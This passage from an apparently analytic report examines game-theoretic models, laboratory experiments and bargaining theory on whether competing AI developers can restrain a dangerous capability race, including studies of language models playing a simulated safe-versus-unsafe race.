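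The attack on Hugging Face contradicts one assumption here, that a model is harmless until it is deployed. If a model can be dangerous while it is still hidden, racing in secret becomes less attractive, because a firm takes on the risk before it earns anything. But the danger also begins before the firm's rival has seen anything to respond to.

### What the model leaves out

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. According to the paper, any concern for wider losses would make pacing easier to sustain. But because the model leaves those losses out, a "low" hazard can be very high by the public's standards. In the worked case, a hazard of 0.09 a year is too low to support permanent pacing, yet ten years of racing at that hazard gives a 59% chance of disaster.

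Firms do not always prefer the safest arrangement. In the middle region, when r + λ is below α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that leaves both firms better off than pacing does. One firm develops past the threshold while the other holds back, and later they switch roles. The worked case satisfies r + λ < α at every hazard from 0.1 to 0.25. Firms that learned to cooperate might therefore settle on taking turns at dangerous work, and people outside the two companies would have no way to object.

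The model also assumes that safety progress comes from outside, at a rate the firms don't affect, whereas real developers do safety research themselves. If one developer's findings protect all of them, each has a reason to free-ride on the others' research, which would lower g and make pacing less likely. A long pause could also slow safety work if that work needs access to more capable models.

Both firms also know where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, so a cautious company could see a broken agreement where a more optimistic one saw ordinary progress. Askell and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2019, that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it.

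### How much trust cooperation needs

In the same 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. They start from a general payoff table, in which a company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. A company that expects its rival to cooperate with probability *p* should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The first factor, high trust, means a higher *p*, and each of the other four changes one of the payoffs.

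For developer A at h = 4, this rule gives the 75% threshold from the earlier table. Improving a single payoff by one unit lowers the trust that A needs:

| Factor | Change at h = 4 | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 75% |
| Shared upside | Mutual pacing pays 8 instead of 7 | 60% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone pays 5 instead of 6 | 60% |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone pays 0 instead of −1 | 67% |
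| Shared downside | Mutual racing pays 1 instead of 2 | 67% |

The list predates the current contest but is still a useful way to sort its pressures. A close race, for instance, increases what a company gains by defecting alone, so its rivals trust it less. Because trust and incentives affect each other, Askell and colleagues thought a company could start a virtuous circle by being open about its intentions.

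Some industries have tried to regulate themselves. Observers generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that one reason is the nuclear institute's agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. AI companies would have no such regulator, so their attempts to regulate themselves may be less successful.

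### Who goes first

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh completed in August 2026, models two firms whose decisions to stop development are permanent. Risk exists only while at least one firm is still developing. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. At that point, the first firm to stop knows that the other will see this and stop too.

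When news that a firm has stopped racing travels slowly, each firm prefers that the other stop first. The firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger until its rival finds out. In the paper's main numerical example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive.

Doubt about the rival can be worse. Suppose that each firm thinks the other may be a type that will never stop, and that news takes two periods on average. The same example then gives these results:

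- If each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, two willing firms may still race forever, but the chance of that has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises.

So little trust is enough because the hazard in the example is extreme: on average, disaster strikes after one period of racing.

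Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help firms stop racing. It makes stopping first safer, but it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until its rival has visibly stopped. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8%, they can stop together when news takes longer than 2.3 periods on average. With average delays between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium is an endless race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay is below 0.6 periods.

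#### Conditional promises

A conditional promise can remove the danger of going first. Suppose that A and B can each sign a binding promise to pace that takes effect only if the other signs. At h = 1, a developer that signs gets 7 if its rival also signs. If the rival refuses, the promise lapses, both race and each gets 5, as if nobody had signed. Signing therefore never lowers a developer's payoff and may raise it by 2, so both developers can end up pacing even in a prisoner's dilemma.

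Without an authority to enforce it, a developer that has signed a "binding" promise can still race in secret, so the promise needs the same support from detection and retaliation as any other. It does give developers a common starting date and an agreed test of who has kept it.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes one such design. Each lab makes its own agreement with the same outside auditor, who tests all of their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A lab promises to pause certain research if one of its models fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Since all the labs pause on the same signal, none has to wait for proof that a rival has paused first. A lab whose model fails also falls less far behind its rivals, so it has less reason to hide the result. The drawback is that careful labs must pause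 research when another lab's model fails.

A company could instead slow down unconditionally and hope that others follow. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a 2026 model by three economists predicts that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. In Gan's three-lab model, however, when one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if the rule bound all three. Gan adds that rivals' reactions depend on how the market rewards the leader, so rivals might not slow down at all.

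### A third developer

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms and no newcomers, while the real industry has several leaders and many pursuers. Adding firms can make restraint harder to sustain, because each firm then has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by breaking away. Suppose n firms share a market worth 1 a round as long as they all hold back. A firm that breaks away takes the whole market for one round, and after that competition leaves everyone with nothing. Holding back is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and breaking away is worth 1. Restraint therefore requires δ of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five.

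A also becomes less confident that everyone will hold back as the number of rivals grows. If a single racer is enough to spoil restraint, and A is 90% sure of each rival's restraint independently, then it is 81% sure that two rivals will hold back and 73% sure that three will. At h = 4, A needs to be 75% sure, so adding the third rival would lead it to race.

Restraint is also possible in larger groups. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for firms that immediately see each other's decisions extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop, and that each of them can count on being seen in the same way, until the last firm stops too. But this requires every firm to follow in turn, which is hard to expect of companies that often cannot see each other's work.

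Experiments on ordinary markets give indirect evidence. Participants play firms that can all earn more by limiting output or keeping prices high, and economists call doing this without an agreement tacit collusion. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) found some collusion between two firms and none among four or five. Groups of three tended to produce about as much as the theory of self-interested competition predicts. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants, and found that tacit collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four.

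It is less clear that the number of firms itself causes this pattern. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* attributes it to how extra firms change the incentives or which outcome seems the obvious one to aim for. If that is right, several AI developers could still restrain themselves under the right payoffs. Communication also helps rivals hold back. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) found that firms that could communicate earned higher profits, whatever their number. None of these markets involved the risk of a shared disaster, which would give participants another reason to hold back.

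More firms can also speed up the race that restraint is meant to prevent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources and finds that a more fragmented industry puts more of those resources into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race at an expected loss, as Tan's rivals do. A successful agreement could make this worse by keeping profits high enough to attract new firms, which the existing members would then have to persuade to join or race against.

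### A fast follower

A developer that is a few months behind the leaders and never agreed to their restraint can still undermine it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for two countries, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. With the paper's illustrative numbers, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

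If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. The follower slows down but the gap still narrows, so both points in Shulman's exchange about copying hold in this model. A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead indefinitely only if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone.

Suppose both sides agree to pause. In Gan's example, each side gets 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other never responds, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A side that discovers cheating does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6), so its threat to restart is believable. A 32% chance of catching the cheat in time is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the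 same as from cooperating. At that detection rate, a side that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The protection weakens with time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which lets a follower that breaks the agreement catch up faster. The time it needs falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of pausing and to 5.7 after two. Detecting a violation in time then takes more monitoring, and in Gan's example the cost of monitoring exceeds the gains from cooperation after about 19 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close the original gap in 4.4 months.

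These dates depend on assumed payoffs and on treating a temporary lead as valuable in itself. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

Open-weight AI adds a difficulty that these models do not cover. Once a follower publishes its weights, anyone with enough computing power can continue training them, and the leaders cannot make a conditional promise with everyone who has downloaded them. Racing in retaliation would not bring the weights back. A company that gives its models away may also have less profit to lose from a renewed race, so the threat of one would deter it less. The leaders may see it as the rival in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. In a model like *Cooperating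 against Catastrophe*, where only capabilities above the threshold are dangerous, restraint by the leaders would still gain time, since a follower adds no danger until it passes the threshold. How much time depends on whether safety research advances faster than the follower.

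## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

The theory so far assumes that rivals work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experiments can test whether people do this, but few have studied races in which speed brings danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 volunteers recruited online played such a race for small sums of money.

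### A race between two people

Each volunteer represented a company in a race against one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

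A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum, m, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Depending on the treatment, m was 10%, 60% or 90%.

Suppose first that players can only choose Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout. Over the expected nine rounds, a player's average payoff in points is:

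| Player's strategy | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − m) | 68 × (1 − m) |

Two Safe players have no reason to switch once m reaches 0.515, the point at which 121.6 × (1 − m) falls to 59. Two Unsafe players have no reason to switch until m reaches 0.921. Between those thresholds, both players choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe are equilibria, so the 60% and 90% treatments are assurance games. In the 10% treatment, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

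In the 60% assurance game, Safe is the better choice only for a player who thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to play Safe. In the 90% assurance game, a 3% likelihood is enough, so one would expect players to be far more cautious.

The players showed no such difference. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the opposite prediction. They had also expected players' general attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but the attitudes did not.

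At 10% risk, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, but the gap may not come from the lower risk. The researchers added this treatment later, and South Africans made up 69% of its players, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. In regressions that control for nationality, the level of risk has no significant effect.

### What moved the players

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This resembles the retaliation in models of repeated play, although it may also reflect a fear of falling behind. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

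The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' opening moves. In contrast, the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal.

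The rules give trailing players another reason to take risks. A player who loses the race never faces the setback, however recklessly they played. Someone who expects to lose can therefore choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points a round at no risk. An AI developer that falls behind has no such protection, because its models can still cause a disaster.

A player's setback cannot hurt the rival, so the experiment tests how people compete for a prize when their risk-taking endangers only themselves. It does not test how they handle a shared catastrophe.

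### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had AI language models play the same game, with each model racing a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the seven models compared with them ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were on the cautious side, at 22% and 33%.

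The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The first row below comes from an evolutionary model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population and players can copy a rival's last move. The human figures exclude the first round.

| Share of Unsafe choices | m = 10% | m = 60% | m = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
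| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% is therefore far from its rate at either level. Two copies of a model would also score best by switching in this way. At 10% risk, two players who always choose Unsafe have an expected score of 61.2 points each, compared with 59 for two who always choose Safe. At 90% risk, the expected score for always choosing Unsafe falls to 6.8.

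A model can match the human average without behaving like a person. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of a person's next move, was a weak predictor of the model's. Pham and colleagues grouped players by their moves and positions over five rounds and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared among people but only two in Claude Opus 5.

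The models' choices depended heavily on how the prompt described the company's executive. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher who uses language models to stand in for AI executives could therefore get almost any result by choosing the model and the prompt.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with more players. The payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of adding competitors.

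It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on a different, fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do better, but five of the seven models in the main comparison are small or low-cost versions, despite the word "frontier" in the paper's subtitle.

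### When everyone shares the loss

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game about a shared disaster, with climate change in mind. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, they all kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability announced at the start.

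Ten groups played at each level of risk. Five reached the target when the chance of loss was 90%, one did at 50% and none did at 10%.

The failures at 10% make sense, because a player who gives a fair share of the target keeps €20 if the group reaches it, while a player in a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of €36. At 90%, players in a group that contributes nothing keep an average of only €4, yet half the groups still failed. Reaching the target and contributing nothing are both equilibria at that risk. Within any group, whoever gives less ends up with more, which tempts each player to let the others make up a shortfall.

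People at least became more cooperative as the danger grew. Huynh, Pham and colleagues ran 3,950 games of this kind with five language models (*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, 2026) and found that the models responded much less to risk. Four of the models gave roughly a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and giving could only lose them money. Several could identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but this hardly changed what they gave.

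Such habits can make a group look safer than it is. In mixed groups where the other members contributed exactly their fair share, one model that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss the target. Groups that had contributed more than they needed to could absorb the shortfall.

Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied whoever earned more. With only six agents, all in one group, the model that gave the least became more common, and groups succeeded less often. In a larger population that mixed at random, a model that gave exactly its fair share did best when the risk was moderate or high. A few AI companies that compare themselves mainly with one another are probably more like the single group.

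### Why an unknown threshold undoes cooperation

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players, unlike those in Milinski's game, don't know how much is needed to prevent the disaster. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

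| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for disaster made it collapse. In 16 of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, players bought so few chips that disaster was certain. Players had pledged nearly 16 chips each but bought about eight.

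The payoffs explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each. If the tenth player skips five expensive chips, he saves €5, but the group misses the threshold and he loses €15 in the disaster. The same is true for every player, so nobody gains by buying fewer.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also pays each player €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and is worth €0.20 to the buyer, but €2 to all ten players together. The unknown threshold turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the group would gain if everyone bought more, but each player does better by leaving it to the others.

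A smaller range makes each chip more valuable. If the range is w chips wide, another chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds €1 only when w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, report that 80% of groups in that experiment avoided disaster with a known threshold, 40% with a range of 145 to 155, and none with a range of 140 to 160 or wider. This roughly matches the calculated dividing line, although most groups failed even with the 145 to 155 range.

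In practice, knowledge of a threshold may improve as people approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, using a version of Milinski's game in which a group that fell short lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through some of them received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. To compare the groups, the researchers counted how many had raised at least $120:

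| Information about the target | Groups that raised $120 |
|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 7 of 10 |

The precise warning seems to have helped, but with ten groups in each condition, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. Only two of the groups with the precise warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

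For AI, these results weaken one of the more hopeful conclusions from theory. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pace themselves along a safety threshold because both know where it is. Real developers do not know which capability would be the first to make a catastrophe likely, and no safety test comes close to locating it within 10%. If each further step adds only a little to the danger, a developer can reasonably think its next step will probably not cause a catastrophe. Developers could agree on a line, which would make violations easier to recognise. But crossing an agreed line does not by itself cause a disaster, so fear of disaster would deter them less. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore advise treaty negotiators not to rely on that fear alone.

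These games differ from AI development in that players' contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. An AI developer might cross a dangerous threshold alone, and no amount of restraint by its rivals would offset that.

Communication helped in several experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which software made three of six players give the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. The three who kept their money went on giving less than the others, even though they were richer. When the players could exchange non-binding pledges, the richer ones offered to make up the difference, and groups succeeded much more often. Leading AI companies might similarly use pledges to reassure weaker rivals. In the Magdeburg experiment, however, players kept their pledges when the threshold was known and mostly broke them when it was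 not, so communication is probably not enough when incentives discourage cooperation.

### From students to companies

Most players in the shared-loss games were students, and all the experiments used small stakes. The prize in the AI race was £2. Hurlstone and colleagues paid an average of about $20, half of it for attending. Barrett and Dannenberg gave everyone an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. An executive who could lose a company, or who thinks everyone might die, may be much more careful. But the prospect of enormous profits could make the same executive bolder, and these experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

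Companies also decide differently from the players, who were anonymous and had minutes to choose. AI executives know one another, have expert advice, answer to investors and can negotiate for months. A 56% rate of Unsafe play is therefore almost no evidence of how often a real developer will cut corners on safety.

Comparisons within an experiment are more useful because only one condition changes, while the stakes and the kind of player stay the same. The best-supported finding from these comparisons is the effect of threshold uncertainty, which was very large in Germany, appeared again in Australia under different rules, and follows from incentives that companies would face too. The evidence on the effect of falling behind is much weaker.

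Even in the shared-loss games, the players bore all the losses from a disaster, whereas AI developers would bear only a small part of them.

Role-playing exercises can include more of the politics. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In its basic form, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among possible AI advances and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then works out the consequences.

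Races destabilised the simulated world. The teams often negotiated international agreements, but keeping those agreements robust was a recurring problem. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, the interests of companies and governments were hard to align, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

These findings come from interviews with three senior facilitators about what they remembered, and the exercise had no control group. Its designers built it around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so the design partly created the danger that players faced. The sessions are a good source of scenarios for testing a plan for restraint, but they cannot show how likely those scenarios are.

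## Why private bargaining over the risk breaks down

In the models and experiments so far, nobody could pay a developer to hold back. Such payments might change the outcome a great deal, because racing can do far more damage than it earns the developer. At h = 1 in the payoff table for developers A and B, if A breaks away from mutual pacing, A gains 2, B loses 5, and the public loses 1,000. If B and the public together paid A 3 to keep pacing, all of them would be better off than if A broke away.

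### Coase's argument

The idea that people can settle an externality this way comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that payment by keeping it. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3, so the law determines who pays but doesn't change the size of the herd.

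Sometimes the cheapest solution is for the victim to avoid the damage. Suppose a farmer earns a $2 profit from a field where a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, he would pay up to $3 for the farmer to leave the field unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything above $2. Coase concluded that harm is reciprocal. Protecting the farmer hurts the rancher, so the question is which harm is more worth avoiding.

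Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) states that voluntary bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and perfectly enforced, everyone has full information, and negotiation costs nothing. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The paper adds that nobody has proved the theorem in full generality. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) ranks it among the most influential and controversial ideas in postwar economics.

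In the payoff table, the theorem holds whichever side has the initial right. If A has a right to race, B and the public can pay it any amount between 2 and 1,005 to pace. If B and the public have a right to safety, A must pay them at least 1,005 for permission to race, and racing would gain it only 2. A paces in both cases. If racing were worth 2,000 to A, it would race in both cases, turning down their offers in the first and buying their permission in the second.

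Coase thought that bargaining has costs in practice, because the parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps it. He thought these transaction costs could rule out a private solution for something like factory smoke, which may affect a vast number of people, and that government regulation could then do better. But he warned that regulation has costs too, and that market failure does not by itself justify it.

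### Bargaining with the whole world

Catastrophic AI risk affects far more people than factory smoke does. If it cost $1 to negotiate with each of the world's roughly eight billion people, one agreement would cost $8 billion, and a new model with different risks might require another agreement. Developers also may not know whom they are endangering. OpenAI could not have bargained with Hugging Face before the July attack, because it did not expect its test to reach that company.

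Some of the people affected cannot bargain. Children cannot sign contracts, and people not yet born cannot offer money or refuse consent, although a catastrophe that ended humanity would deprive them of any life. A trustee could negotiate for future people, but they could not choose or dismiss the trustee.

If the public holds the right, each person can block a deal by refusing. If each person independently has a 99.9% chance of accepting a developer's offer, the chance that 1,000 people all accept is 37%, and the chance that 10,000 do is about 1 in 22,000. Some may refuse because they think the risk is too high and others because they hope for more money, and the developer cannot easily tell them apart.

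Private information can prevent a worthwhile deal even between two parties. Suppose that restraint is worth 60 to the public and that its cost to a developer, which only the developer knows, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the public can make only one offer, its best offer is 30, because the higher chance of acceptance from offering more wouldn't make up for the larger payment. The developer accepts 30% of the time, but restraint is worth more than it costs 60% of the time, so half of the worthwhile deals never happen. Other ways of negotiating may do better, but Ellingsen and Paltseva cite a 1983 result by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showing that private information can make some loss unavoidable.

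The parties may also disagree about how large the risk is. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that work despite such disagreement and don't require anyone to disclose what they know. The payments depend partly on how each party's behavior compares with the average and partly on results that everyone can observe. Such payments are hard to apply to rare disasters. Nobody could make them after a large enough catastrophe, and years without one would do little to show whose estimate of the risk was right. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely if the annual risk were 1% and 99% likely if it were 0.1%.

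A deal in which the public pays developers not to race would also be hard to enforce. A developer might take the money and race in secret. The public can stop paying if inspectors catch it in time, but if the secret work causes a disaster, there may be no court left to hear the case, and damages could not replace what people had lost. Even before a disaster, enforcing the contract requires an authority that can act against companies in several countries. The Coase theorem assumes that such an authority already exists.

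Paying developers for restraint could also encourage threats. Coase acknowledged that a rancher might enlarge his herd to get more money out of the farmer, but he treated this as a preliminary to the deal, with no effect on the final number of cattle. An AI developer that raced to strengthen its bargaining position, however, could cause a disaster before any deal was signed. New companies might also start racing in order to be paid to stop.

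### Free-riding on a payment for restraint

If developers have the right to race, the public must pay them to hold back, and each person is tempted to let others pay. Suppose a developer will hold back if at least three people pay it 4 each. Everyone values its restraint at 10, whether or not they pay, and the developer keeps any payments even if fewer than three people contribute.

In a group of three, everyone paying is an equilibrium. Each person gets 10 − 4 = 6, and anyone who refused would get nothing, because the other two payments would not be enough.

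Suppose restraint is worth 10 to each of ten people, and securing it takes three payments of 4. One person's payment makes a difference only if exactly two of the other nine pay, so paying is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 0.4. If each of the others pays with probability p, the chance is 36p²(1 − p)⁷, which peaks at about 0.31 when p is 2/9. The only equilibrium in which everyone acts alike is therefore for nobody to pay, although restraint would be worth 100 to the group and cost only 12.

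In other equilibria, exactly three people pay and seven free-ride. The outcome then depends on each payer, so none has a reason to stop. But the game doesn't determine which three pay, and everyone would rather be among the seven, who get 10 instead of 6.

It helps to refund people when fewer than three pay, because there is then a second equilibrium in which everyone acts alike. Each person pays with a probability of about 26%, and the group buys restraint about 52% of the time. But in the same kind of equilibrium, a group of a hundred people that needs thirty payers succeeds only about 3% of the time. Requiring everyone to pay would make each person decisive again, but it would also let any one person block the purchase. McEvoy observes in *Not It* that most coalitions formed to provide a shared benefit don't require everyone to join, which creates an incentive to free-ride.

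The example simplifies a model from Dixit and Olson's *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). They argue that in truly voluntary bargaining, people first decide whether to take part, and those who join then negotiate. Even if the negotiation always succeeds, too few people may join. Their results range from extreme inefficiency to full efficiency, but very small transaction costs are enough to undo the efficient outcome. They also describe a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency, though private bargaining was supposed to make coercion unnecessary.

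Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested the model in a laboratory and found that people free-rode somewhat less than it predicts, so groups did better than expected, especially when there were more players, but still fell short of full efficiency. Letting participants talk beforehand made little difference. These groups were far smaller than the public at risk from AI. For very large groups, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, find that even a well-designed organisation either almost always succeeds or almost always fails, depending on how quickly the share of members who must contribute falls as the group grows. Smaller groups can gain substantially from being organised.

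### Deals among developers

Frontier developers are few and can easily find one another, so they avoid many of these problems. At h = 1, B could afford to pay A to keep pacing without help from the public. But they would be protecting only themselves. If racing earned A 6 instead of 2, A could compensate B for B's loss of 5 and race with B's agreement, while the public still lost 1,000.

A third developer can make agreements unstable. Suppose a deal among developers A, B and C is worth 12 in total, a deal between any two is worth 9 to that pair, and a developer left out gets nothing. If all three agree and take 4 each, A and B can leave and take 4.5 each. C can then offer A 5 to switch partners, keeping 4 for itself. B would then get nothing, so it has a reason to make C a better offer. No division of the 12 prevents this, because each pair would need at least 9 to stay, which would take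 13.5 in total.

The core of such a game is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, and here it is empty. In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen argued that an empty core defeats the Coase theorem. Ellingsen and Paltseva disagree, because an empty core means that the theory makes no prediction, not that it predicts failure. A contract that could be dissolved only if all three developers agreed would stop them from switching coalitions, if someone could enforce it. Even binding contracts may not be enough. Ray and Vohra's *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001) treats the way coalitions form as a possible source of inefficiency when everyone has full information and can make binding agreements.

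A developer may also do better by not negotiating at first. Ellingsen and Paltseva give the example of two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they share the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. If one family instead refuses to contribute and offers to pay for access later, the two split the value of that access equally. The family that builds then gains 4 from the good cable or 5 from the poor one, so it builds the poor one. The family that waited gains 10, which is more than the 8 it would gain by sharing the good cable. Each family would therefore like the other to build, and sharing the good cable is not an equilibrium.

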